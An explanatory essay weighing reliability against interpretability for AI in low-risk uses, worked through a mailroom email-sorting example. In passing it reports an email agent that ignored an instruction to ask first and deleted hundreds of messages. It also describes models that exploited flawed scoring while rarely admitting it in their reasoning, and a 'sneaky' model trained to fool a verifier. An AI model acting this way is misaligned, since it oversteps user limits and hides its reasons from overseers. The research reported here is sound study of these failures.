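# Reliability versus interpretability as design priorities for AI in low-risk settings

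## What do reliability, interpretability and low risk mean?

A reliable artificial intelligence (AI) system consistently gives correct results, and an interpretable one reaches its results in a way that people can follow. Designers can often achieve a good deal of both, but sometimes the more reliable system is harder to follow, and they have to choose.

Suppose a company wants software to sort its incoming email into folders for orders, invoices, complaints and junk. One product is a list of forty rules. A clerk can read the list in ten minutes and see which rule sorted any message. The other is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers fitted to past examples. It files 98 out of 100 messages correctly, compared with 94 for the rules, but nobody, including its builders, can trace how a message ended up in a particular folder. If a misfiled message wastes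 half a minute of somebody's time, most managers would choose the network. But that half minute is an assumption, and the accuracy figures don't show much about how the two products fail. People also mean several different things by "following" a system.

### Reliability and accuracy

Engineers had a definition of reliability long before AI. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US standards agency is now revising, takes it from an international standard: a reliable item does its required job without failing, over a stated period and under stated conditions. To apply this definition, somebody must first decide what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face and what conditions it will run in. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody has yet settled any of these questions for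 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. An agent can reach the right outcome unsafely, and it may encounter web pages and instructions that its designers didn't anticipate. The questions are easier to answer for an email sorter, because a message in the wrong folder is a failure and last year's mail is a fair sample of next year's.

Rabanser and colleagues replace the old definition of reliability with four parts, which they draw from practice in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries.

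- **Consistency** is sameness across repeated runs. The same message, sorted twice under the same conditions, should land in the same folder.
- **Robustness** is steady performance when conditions change in ways that should not matter: a supplier rewords its invoices, a date format changes, a server times out.
- **Predictability** is honest confidence. When a system attaches 80% confidence to its answers, about 80% of them should be right (calibration), and its right answers should carry more confidence than its wrong ones (discrimination). A sorter with poor calibration but good discrimination is still useful, because the company can send the least confident tenth of messages to a clerk.
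- **Safety**, in a narrow sense, is a limit on how bad the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-managing agents that both succeed on 80% of tasks. One occasionally misnames a folder. The other permanently deletes shared documents.

They compute the safety score as 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity. They keep it out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide a rare disaster among many harmless runs. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, add two more parts, recoverability (whether the system can recover from a failure) and governability (whether people can keep it under control). They also count it as a success when a system stops and hands a case to a person instead of inventing an answer.

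Accuracy, the share of cases a system gets right on average, is only one ingredient in all this. The score that Rabanser and colleagues use for outcome consistency shows why. Run the system several times on each task and let p be the share of runs that succeed. A result that comes out right with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Divide the variance by that maximum and subtract from 1, and the result is 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)². The score is the average of this quantity over all tasks:

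C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ the success rate on task t.

Two sorters can both be 90% accurate but score differently. The first has a 90% chance of sorting each message correctly on any run, so each task scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, and so does the whole system. (With only five runs per task, as in the study, the estimate would be somewhat high, averaging about 0.71.) The second sorts the same 90% of messages correctly on every run and the other 10% incorrectly on every run. Each task then scores 1, including the ones it always fails, so the system also scores 1.

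Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved only a little over two years of rapid gains in accuracy. They regard fixed failures as far more manageable than ones that vary from run to run, which seems right for most purposes. For example, if the second sorter always misfiles supplier statements, the company can discover this and route them to a clerk. But if the first sorter's errors are independent from run to run, running it three times and taking the majority raises its accuracy to 97.2%, while repetition doesn't help the second. In some low-risk uses, people also want variation. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score perfectly on consistency but be nearly useless, as Rabanser and colleagues concede.

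Much of the literature uses the word "accuracy" where this subject needs "reliability". Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, frame the choice as one between accuracy and interpretability. NIST does the same when it lists the trade-offs that organisations may face. A finding that a readable model matches an opaque one on accuracy is therefore only partial evidence about reliability, because the two may still differ in how they cope with reworded invoices or in how bad their worst mistakes are. The network's 98% is only partial evidence of its reliability for the same reason.

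### Three things people call interpretability

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain something, or present it, in terms a human can understand. NIST separates "explainability" (how a system reached a decision) from "interpretability" (why, and what the output means to the user), but other authors draw the distinction differently or not at all. Here, interpretability means the degree to which people can follow how a system reaches its outputs. An opaque system, or black box, is one whose route from input to output people cannot follow. According to Rudin and colleagues, the formula may be too complicated for anyone to understand, or its owner may keep it secret. If a vendor sold the forty rules as a sealed product, the system would be opaque to the company even though the rules are very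 simple.

Even in this sense, three different things go by the name.

The most demanding sense of interpretability requires a model simple enough to read, such as a rule list, a short decision tree or an additive model. Additive models have the form F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, so each feature contributes separately to the result, and a person can plot each contribution to see its effect. Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model by constraints that make it easier to understand, and those constraints can vary by field. A clerk can read a list of forty rules but probably not a list of four thousand, even if each rule is readable on its own.

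A post hoc explanation uses a separate method to account for an opaque system's output without changing the system. Two common methods, LIME and SHAP, alter the input and observe how the output changes. If deleting "overdue" from a message makes the network file it under orders instead of invoices, the method attributes some of the original result to that word. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that such explanations are approximations and can differ from the real computation. Rudin and colleagues give an example from criminal justice. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a secret formula that US courts use to predict reoffending, found that race mattered in the approximation, and concluded that race mattered in COMPAS itself. This conclusion does not follow, because an approximation can depend on race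 even if the original formula does not. A clerk reading an explanation of the mail sorter could make the same mistake, though the stakes would be far lower.

Newer tools translate a language model's internal activity into sentences, which are much easier to read than a list of weighted words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that these tools are trained to produce text from which the activity can be reconstructed, and that this training doesn't require the text to be a true description of what the model did.

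Visible reasoning, or chain of thought, is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) collect evidence that this text often doesn't explain the answer, even though it looks like the most natural explanation. They call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to produce the output. In one experiment they review, researchers slipped an answer into the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. It combined something like a lookup table for rough sums with exact addition, but its written account described carrying digits.

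*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues instead that reasoning that leaves out a planted hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text cannot list every influence on an answer. An incomplete account is enough for a clerk looking for a clue about which messages to double-check, but not for a manager who wants proof that the sorter ignores senders' names. Researchers often need an account that can serve as proof, and assume they have one. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers, and about 21.7% based central claims on the assumption that visible reasoning is a true account of how a model works.

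Pan and colleagues go further and count a correct answer that follows an invalid chain of reasoning as a reliability failure. This seems too strict for sorting email. Invalid reasoning does no harm when a complaint still reaches the complaints folder, though it may be a sign of errors on later messages.

Some systems fall between these kinds. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Steerling-8B. This language model is far too large to read, but its builders trained it from the start so that they could trace its output to parts of the input, human concepts and training data. For such cases, Gao and colleagues consider interpretability built in if the readable components are part of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output.

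Different people need different kinds of interpretability. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) note in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that a developer or regulator may want to understand a system's behaviour over all its inputs, while a layperson may want to know why it made one prediction. In the mailroom, the developer has the strongest case for a readable model because she has to find out why one supplier's invoices keep getting missorted, though a post hoc explanation may suggest a cause for her to test. A reviewer who checks the sorter's output needs a hint about which messages to doubt that can be read in seconds. The user occasionally wants to know why an order was in the junk folder. A customer whose complaint went missing may be owed an explanation but mostly wants the complaint answered.

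### Low risk

A low-risk setting is a use in which a single error does little harm and people can undo it. Many authors, including Rudin and colleagues, call such settings "low-stakes", a concept the AI researcher Paul Christiano has defined formally. Whether a setting qualifies depends on how much harm one error does, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether anyone notices in time. The name of the task is not enough to judge this, because even an error in sorting email, a common example of harmless AI, can be serious, irreversible and noticed too late.

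The error cost is the loss from one error that nobody catches. It is negligible when a holiday photo is tagged with the wrong beach or a spam filter misfiles a newsletter, but the same filter can cause a very large loss if the message is a court order. In March 2014, a Florida court emailed the law firm Odom & Barlow an order on attorneys' fees, and the firm's email system apparently took it for spam and deleted it, according to ABA Journal's *Law firm's automatic deletion of spam emails*. The firm missed its chance to appeal, and the courts refused to reopen the matter. The fees at stake were as high as $1,000,000, according to LMICK's *Failure to Risk Manage Spam Email Costs Firm Opportunity to Appeal*.

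Low risk also differs from having no need for explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim list ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as systems that don't need them. They exempt systems whose errors have no serious consequences, and systems that have been studied at length and validated in real use. Collision avoidance must qualify on the second ground, because its errors can be serious.

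A clerk can reverse a misfiling by dragging the message back, but may have no way to recover a deleted message. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, let an OpenClaw agent manage her email after it had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Goldman (2026) reported that in the real inbox the agent did not follow her instruction to ask before acting and began deleting emails. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) records hundreds of lost emails, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop the agent. This was also a failure of robustness, because the agent's good record in the test inbox did not carry over to the real one.

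Governments use reversibility in much the same way. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a compulsory questionnaire for automated decisions in the Canadian government, sorts systems into four levels of impact, based partly on how long a decision lasts and whether officials can reverse it. An earlier version of the tool described decisions at the bottom level as "reversible and brief" and those at the top as "irreversible and perpetual". Oddly, the current version tells officials who do not know the answer to a question to choose the lowest-scoring option, which makes a system look safer when they know less about it.

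The remaining test is whether people will notice an error while they can still reverse it. A draft letter passes because the writer reads it before sending it. The law firm failed this test too. According to The Law for Lawyers Today, its side learned of the order only after 30 days, when the time to appeal had run out. The firm could have asked the court for another copy on any earlier day, but it discovered the error so late that the error was in practice irreversible.

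People usually have to notice the system's errors. In human review, a person checks an output before it takes effect or while it can still be reversed. The detection rate is the share of the system's errors that this person catches. If the sorter misfiles 20 messages in a day and the clerk finds 15, the detection rate is 75%. Overreliance occurs if the clerk looks at one of the other five and accepts the wrong folder because the software chose it.

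So the company's network is in a low-risk setting if it only moves messages, nothing like a court order comes to that address, and somebody skims the junk folder every afternoon. If the network deleted junk after an hour, the setting would no longer be low-risk, even though the network would still be 98% accurate.

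## Does making an AI system interpretable make it less reliable?

The mailroom's neural network outperforms its list of rules, 98% to 94%, but those figures are only illustrative. If readable systems usually trail by that much, the company has to choose between reliability and interpretability. If somebody can usually build a readable sorter that also reaches 98%, the company should use that one.

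Whether making an AI system interpretable makes it less reliable depends mostly on its input. When the input is a table whose columns each mean something on their own, such as an email sender's country or the number of attachments, interpretable models perform nearly as well as most opaque ones and sometimes better. On raw text and images, models simple enough for a person to read perform much worse than opaque ones.

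### Tables of data

Rudin and colleagues write the training of a readable model as a single problem. Among all the models f in some family, find the one that minimises

(1/n) Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C × InterpretabilityPenalty(f)

where z₁ to zₙ are the n training examples and the loss measures how wrong f is on each. The penalty measures how hard f is to read, for instance by counting its rules. Designers can also impose hard limits, such as a maximum of fifty rules.

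The constant C sets how heavily complexity is penalized. Suppose the loss is the share of messages misfiled and the penalty is C times the number of rules. A list of 40 rules misfiles 6% of messages, and a list of 100 rules misfiles 4%. With C = 0.001, the short list scores 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10 and the long one 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14, so training favors the short list, which has the lower score. With C = 0.0001, the scores are 0.064 and 0.050, which favors the long one. The two lists tie at about C = 0.00033, where the penalty for 60 extra rules cancels out the gain of two percentage points in accuracy. Designers can tune C on data held back from training, or set it according to how much accuracy they would give up for a shorter list.

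In one sense this formula guarantees a trade-off, because the best model in a restricted family can never fit the training data better than the best model in a larger family that contains it. Rudin and colleagues don't dispute this, and they accept that extremely small models almost always lose some accuracy. But they call the conflict between accuracy and interpretability a false dichotomy, claiming that there is no scientific evidence for a *general* trade-off once one counts the whole process of collecting data, training a model, finding its faults and training it again.

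One of their reasons is that interpretability helps with troubleshooting. A team that can read its model may notice that it depends on a mistyped field, correct the data and make the model more accurate. Their main example is COMPAS, a secret formula for predicting reoffending. It can require more than 130 variables, so typing errors affect its results, yet it seems no more accurate than a small decision tree with a couple of variables. This shows that an opaque model can be needlessly complicated, but not that teams with readable models generally end up with better ones. A company that buys a finished mail sorter and never retrains it will also gain little from troubleshooting.

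Rudin and colleagues' other reason is the Rashomon effect, which the statistician Leo Breiman named after a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. For many problems, many different models have almost the same error. If L* is the lowest error that any model in the family achieves, the Rashomon set contains every model f whose error L(f) is at most L* + ε, for some small tolerance ε. They cite a result that a large Rashomon set is more likely to contain interpretable models, whose error would be at most ε above L*.

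The argument is strongest when the outcome is partly random, because even a complex model cannot predict the random part, and many models reach the same maximum accuracy. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* recommends simple models for noisy data and mentions that simple trading rules did well on financial data. The argument is weaker for sorting email, because most messages have a clearly correct folder. The maximum accuracy is therefore high, and a model that draws finer distinctions can keep improving.

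A large Rashomon set also makes it harder to learn about the world from a readable model. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found that different ways of training additive models can produce equally accurate models that contradict each other. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that additive models with similar performance can show users quite different patterns. Users can see correctly how each model works, but the models can't all be right about the world. This would matter to a manager who read the model to find out why customers complain, but hardly matters to a clerk who wants to know why the sorter misfiled an invoice.

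### What the comparisons found

INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) reports tests on nearly 100 datasets. A more explainable model could replace an opaque one without any loss of accuracy 70% of the time. INSEAD Knowledge gives the figure as "almost 70 percent".

The underlying research covered 90 datasets and capped the readable models at seven rules, tree nodes or coefficients. The best opaque model beat the best readable one on 68.89% of the datasets, by a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. This is compatible with the 70% figure only if small losses were counted as no loss. That may be fair, because the gap was small on most datasets, though it was very large on a few. But finding that the loss is usually small is weaker than finding that there is usually none, and a company can't tell in advance whether its own data will be among the exceptions.

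*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) examined two tasks in detail, finding Portuguese students at risk of failing and estimating house prices in King County, Washington, so that tax assessors know which homes to inspect. Readable and opaque models performed about equally well on general measures such as accuracy. The opaque models did better only on the share of correct picks among the top 25% of cases, which was the measure that mattered to schools and tax offices because they can act on only a limited number of cases. In the same way, two mail sorters with equal accuracy could differ in how well they pick out the few messages that a clerk has time to check.

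Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understood supposedly readable models better than opaque ones, by asking them to predict a model's output and name the feature that mattered most to it. Participants did no better with the readable models. Many who saw a diagram of a decision tree named the feature at the top, whether or not it was the most important. So a company may give up accuracy for a readable model and find that its staff don't understand it any better.

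Larger benchmarks now allow a more precise answer. The strongest interpretable model is usually the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that learns a curve for each feature and often a few surfaces for pairs of features. It is usually compared with boosted trees, an opaque method that adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of earlier trees. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces the October 2026 standings of TabArena, a benchmark that compares 99 methods on 51 datasets. The standings include each method's average gap to the best method on each dataset.

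| Method | Simple enough to read? | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | No | 3.3% |
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | No | 4.4% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | No | 16.7% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | No | 17.1% |
| EBM | Yes, as a set of curves | 20.6% |
| Random forest | No | 22.7% |
| Linear model | Yes | 33.8% |

These gaps are relative, so they look bigger than the absolute differences. As a rough guide, if the best method misfiled 48 messages in 1,000, LimiX-2 would misfile about 49, boosted trees 57 or 58, the EBM 60 and the linear model 72. The readable EBM would misfile two or three more messages per thousand than boosted trees and about eleven more than the best foundation models, but it beats random forests, which are opaque.

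*TabPFN-3* (Prior Labs Team, 2026) describes one of these new foundation models, a neural network trained on vast numbers of artificial tables. The model takes in a company's past examples and the new cases and produces predictions in one pass, without fitting a separate model. Prior Labs writes that over the past year such systems have displaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on small and medium-sized tables. In May 2026, TabPFN-3 led the TabArena benchmark among models that work in a single pass, but by October it was twelfth. Rudin and colleagues' 2021 statement that neural networks generally had no advantage on tables is no longer true.

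The results also depend on which datasets are used. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), the EBM ranked ahead of XGBoost, another form of boosted trees, on a set of regression problems (predicting a number, such as a price). Billa, Orlandi and colleagues compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026). For regression, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best, and features of the dataset helped predict which method would perform best. For classification (such as sorting mail into folders), they found no stable ranking. A company with a classification problem therefore has to try several readable models before it can conclude that readability reduces accuracy.

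An EBM is less clearly readable than the table suggests. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six kinds of model on 40 datasets. The EBM was about as accurate as boosted trees but had 3,273 components on average, mostly entries in lookup tables. Two compact models, with roughly 100 components, trailed the leaders by 0.6 to 1.4 points of AUC. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) The component count overstates how hard an EBM is to read, since a person looks at its curves and not at each entry. But nobody could work through its calculation by hand, as a clerk can with forty rules. Much of the accuracy lost by making models for tabular data readable comes from keeping them short.

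Keeping a model short can also make it less reliable in ways that average accuracy doesn't show. Chang and colleagues found that additive models restricted to very few features can miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly. In the mailroom, a short list of rules might similarly handle the big suppliers well but always misfile the small ones.

Some researchers try to remove the conflict between reliability and interpretability instead of measuring it. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, asked people how well they understood each column of two datasets, one on customers who leave a phone company and one on smoking. They then kept the five columns that people understood best out of the ten most predictive. Classification performance stayed high. This is only a proof of concept, but the method takes little effort, and any designer of a low-risk system could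 copy it.

Li (2026) argues in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* that the trade-off comes from treating explanation and prediction as separate goals. In Li's system, one language model writes explanations of the patterns in the data, a second uses them to make predictions, and a third revises the instructions when the two don't fit. The system beat strong prediction models at predicting customer churn, patient survival and clicks on a live-streaming platform, which is good evidence that written explanations can improve predictions. However, Li calls an explanation faithful when it matches the true relationships in the data, not when it matches the computation inside the system. People can't follow how the language models turn the explanation into a prediction, so the system remains opaque in the sense used here.

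### Easy cases and hard cases

An average gap doesn't show where the additional errors fall. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) measured this in the allocation of donated kidneys. That setting is very high-risk, but the study's design is useful elsewhere.

In the United States, the organisations that recover kidneys offer them to patients in a fixed order of priority. Some kidneys go to waste because the search takes too long. The system estimates the probability p that somebody will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. If p is low, it recommends leaving the usual order to place the kidney faster. Keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the usual order carries a penalty of 1, and leaving the order needlessly carries a penalty of β, so the expected penalty is 1 − p for keeping the order and βp for leaving it. Keeping the order is the better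 choice when 1 − p ≤ βp, which means p ≥ 1/(1 + β). The researchers set β at 0.5, so the threshold is two thirds.

Two readable models, a decision tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a random forest, each estimate p and give a 99% confidence interval. A model recommends an action only if its whole interval lies on one side of the threshold, and otherwise it abstains. If both models recommend the same action, or one recommends an action and the other abstains, the system takes that action. If both abstain or they recommend different actions, the system passes the case to another decision-maker, which was XGBoost in the study but could be a person in practice.

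The readable rules settled 93.5% of 21,574 test cases. The combined system was right 80.2% of the time, compared with 81.5% for XGBoost alone, and its average decision cost was 9.1% higher. Accuracy was almost the same (84.9% against 85.3%) on the 79.4% of kidneys where both readable models recommended the same action, but the gap was much wider on the 14.2% where only one was confident. When that one was the decision tree, for example, accuracy was 56.5%, against 65.8% for XGBoost. This small group accounted for about two thirds of the added cost.

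The percentages won't apply to email, but the pattern probably will. Any sorter can easily file an invoice with "invoice" in the subject line, and the network's advantage comes from unusual messages. A company could therefore use readable rules for the messages that the rules can classify with high confidence and send the rest to the network. It would have a readable explanation for most decisions and lose little accuracy.

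Whether that is worth the trouble depends on the stakes. A loss of 1.3 percentage points in accuracy matters a great deal when the errors waste kidneys. In the mailroom, it means 13 more misfiled messages per thousand, which take six and a half minutes to deal with at half a minute each. Low stakes reduce the harm from both lower accuracy and opacity, so they don't automatically favour the opaque system.

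### Images and text

Interpretable models do well on tables because people have already chosen useful features to record, such as the number of attachments, and the model only has to weigh them. A single pixel or word is far less informative.

An email sorter that adds up a score for each word must give the same total to "The order was fine, the invoice was not" and "The invoice was fine, the order was not", because they contain the same words, even though they belong in different folders. The designer can add scores for pairs of words, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, and some distinctions depend on three words or on the previous message. The model would become too complex for a person to understand long before it sorted email well. Decision trees have a related limit. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that each split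 in a tree tests one feature at a time, and that trees become large and cumbersome when there are many features.

The trade-off between interpretability and reliability is worse for images. A rule about a single pixel is easy to read but useless for recognizing a beach, because moving the camera slightly changes nearly every pixel.

Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have the advantage on such data, but they don't accept that interpretability must therefore reduce accuracy. They change what counts as interpretable to include image networks that compare parts of a new picture with stored examples and let a person see which examples matched. They cite several designs of this kind that kept their accuracy on difficult benchmarks. A photo tagger built this way could show that it matched a patch of sand to an earlier patch of sand. That is useful, but the comparison still takes place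 inside a network that nobody can read. Rudin and colleagues' claim holds for partial interpretability, which they rank below that of a model whose full calculation people can understand.

### Language models

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) measured how much capability language models lose when they are made easier to interpret. They trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, kept only the largest weights (the connections between a model's parts) and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

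They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its performance and counted the connections that remained. The remaining "circuits" were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The one for quotation marks had 12 parts and 9 connections. One part detects a quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and a later part copies that information to the end of the text.

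The researchers found that a circuit for closing nested lists estimated the depth of nesting by averaging over everything earlier in the input. They predicted that long lists would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and they were right. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. In this case, interpretability helped the researchers find a reliability problem, as Rudin and colleagues would expect.

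At a fixed total size, however, making a model sparser made it easier to understand but worse at predicting code. Larger models improved on both counts, but the researchers could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe such models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". A survey published a year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still lists the same limit on size and the same need for much more computing power. The researchers also spent roughly a day interpreting each circuit they studied by hand, so even a sparse model for sorting mail would be a research project for most companies.

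A less demanding goal than making the model itself interpretable is to make its written reasoning easy to check. In 2024, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors in judging them. The researchers then trained a small "verifier" model to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They rewarded a "helpful" model for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and a "sneaky" model for wrong solutions that it accepted. The helpful model's solutions became easier for people to check, but its accuracy improved only about half as much as with training for correctness alone, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax.

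Designers can sometimes make a system easier to interpret by using more computing power rather than giving up accuracy. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and that its reasoning is easier to monitor, though it needs more computation in total. For a low-risk tool that handles thousands of messages a day, the extra computation could easily cost more than the errors it helps prevent.

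All of this is less useful than it seems if the written reasoning leaves out what decided the answer, as it often did in the experiments with planted hints. In the same study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

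Planted hints and broken scoring are artificial, but a model's written reasoning is also likely to omit things in an ordinary task like sorting email. A capable model can pick a folder without writing anything down, so the text may not include its actual reasons. Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer, as when it adds up the lines of an invoice and a clerk can check each sum. In both cases the reasoning is evidence about the answer, but it does not make the model interpretable.

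In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team would move away from trying to explain neural networks completely and toward safety work that could produce results within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such translation tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. If a leading laboratory has stopped aiming for a full explanation in the near term, a company that wants a language model to draft its letters can't expect to buy an equally capable one whose workings it can understand.

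### Accuracy is not the whole comparison

The conflict is therefore real for free text, images, and the most accurate models of tabular data. On many tables it is too small for a user in a low-risk setting to notice, and on some it doesn't exist. But most of these comparisons measure accuracy or something close to it, which is only part of reliability.

A list of rules always gives the same answer to the same input, whereas a language model may not. Accuracy benchmarks do not measure this advantage.

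Either readable or opaque models could be more robust. A rule that looks for "Invoice no." fails as soon as a supplier writes "Bill ref.", while a language model would probably recognize both. However, Rudin and colleagues argue that people can repair a readable model much more easily when conditions change. Billa and colleagues tested their 16 readable methods on data that differed from the training data, but they included no opaque models, so their study can't show which kind is more robust.

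Another gap in the evidence is how serious the errors are. Pollack and colleagues at least assigned different costs to the two kinds of mistake, and the loss from readable rules looked larger in cost (9.1%) than in accuracy (1.3 points). The low-risk equivalent would be to count a deleted order as worse than a misfiled newsletter. A company can test this itself by running both sorters twice on last year's mail, rewording some of the invoices, and checking which sorter loses important messages.

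## What are the arguments for choosing a reliable but opaque system?

People lose something when they can't understand how a system works, so an opaque system can be the wrong choice even if it is more reliable. Some defenders of opaque systems reply that in certain settings people lose very little. Others argue that a good record justifies relying on a system whether or not anybody understands it. This second argument comes mostly from medicine, where errors can do serious harm, and it applies less easily to a low-risk setting such as a mailroom than it seems to.

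### When nobody needs an explanation

The two exemptions that Doshi-Velez and Kim allow, for harmless errors and for well-studied problems, rest on an argument about what explanations are for. With an unstated premise filled in as step 2, it goes like this:

1. People need explanations when they have specified a problem incompletely, because an explanation can bring to light the effects of what they left out.
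2. If errors have no significant consequences, whatever people left out can do little harm. If the problem is well studied and the system has proved itself, they have probably left out little.
3. So in either case they can do without an explanation.

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish an incomplete specification from an uncertain answer. Engineers can quantify their uncertainty about a missile's position, for example, and reason with it. The mailroom network's 2% error rate is uncertainty of this kind, so the manager can plan for it, but she can't plan for a goal she forgot to state. In one of their examples of incompleteness, a clinical system is designed to control cholesterol but doesn't account for whether patients will stick to the treatment. In another, a lender wants to be fair, but its idea of fairness is too abstract to program.

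A low-risk task can be incompletely specified too. Suppose the company wants customers to get prompt answers, but trains its network to file each message where the clerks filed similar ones last year. If the clerks had a habit of putting small customers' complaints under "orders", where they waited for a week, the network will learn the habit. This won't lower its test score, because the test treats the clerks' filing as correct. If the system had been a list of rules, somebody reading it might have spotted the problem.

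One reply is that explanation is only one way to find such gaps, as Doshi-Velez and Kim say. The company could measure how long each group of customers waits for an answer without knowing how the network works. That works if somebody thinks to measure waiting times, but a readable rule can also alert a person who wasn't looking for the problem. So the exemption for harmless errors is sound only if "consequences" covers everything the company cares about, not just the errors its test counts.

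The exemption for well-studied problems suits narrow, stable tasks. Postal code sorting, one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples, qualifies because people write digits in a limited number of ways. A language model that drafts letters may receive almost any request, and Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that nobody can list all the situations in which a system for a complex task may fail. A year of good drafts is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than a year of correctly sorted envelopes. The case for an opaque drafting tool has to rest mainly on its errors doing little harm.

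### A concession from the critics

Rudin and colleagues are among the leading critics of opaque models, so the exceptions they allow carry some weight. They think interpretability is "probably not needed" for low-stakes decisions such as advertising. They also exempt cases where the model is 100% reliable and the explanation would be trivial, such as a finding that a mammogram shows no lesion. Their last exception is for outputs that people can verify or change afterwards, such as an outline of the heart's chambers on a scan.

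The paper doesn't set out a full argument, but its other principles suggest one. Interpretability helps people repair a system and decide whether to trust it. It is worth little when little depends on that trust, or when people can judge each output for themselves. Nobody needs to investigate why a system misfiled a newsletter, for example. The paper contrasts these cases with a self-driving car. Even if the car is very reliable, it is a problem if its vision system fails, it crashes, and nobody can find out why.

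The mammogram exemption has little practical use because hardly any trained model is right every time. A sorter that is right 98% of the time, for example, doesn't qualify.

The exemption for outputs that people can verify is much more useful, and it applies well to low-risk settings. A doctor can see whether a line follows the wall of the heart without knowing how the software drew it. A writer can judge a draft by reading it, and the owner of a photo can see that it doesn't show a beach. But Rudin and colleagues ask only that people be able to verify the output, not that they actually do it. A junk folder is harder to check, because the clerk sees a missing order only if she opens the folder.

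A more basic objection is that an exemption permits a company to use an opaque system but gives it no reason to prefer one. Rudin and colleagues believe that interpretability often improves accuracy, and that belief isn't limited to high-stakes settings. If an interpretable sorter works equally well, the company might as well use it.

The best reply, found in their own paper, is that readable models can be much harder to build. Finding the best short model may take a lot of computation. Developers usually discover problems in the data, and fixing them improves the model but delays its release. Developers and experts in the field may also have to revise their definition of "interpretable" several times. This effort is easy to justify for a model that helps judges or doctors, but for a mail sorter it could be more trouble than the errors it prevents.

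### Cheap errors and valuable answers

Another defence of black boxes starts from costs instead of explanations:

1. A system is worth using if its right answers are worth more in total than its wrong answers cost.
2. In some tasks, a wrong answer costs little compared with the value of a right one.
3. So in those tasks a sufficiently accurate system is worth using, even if nobody can explain its mistakes.

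Targeted advertising is the standard example. An unwanted advertisement costs the seller almost nothing, while a successful one may bring in a sale. A less familiar example comes from materials science, where researchers often need to mark out the objects in a microscope image. Doing this by hand is so slow that they plan their projects to avoid it. An AI system can do it with high but imperfect accuracy, and the work it saves graduate students matters more than a few disputed pixels.

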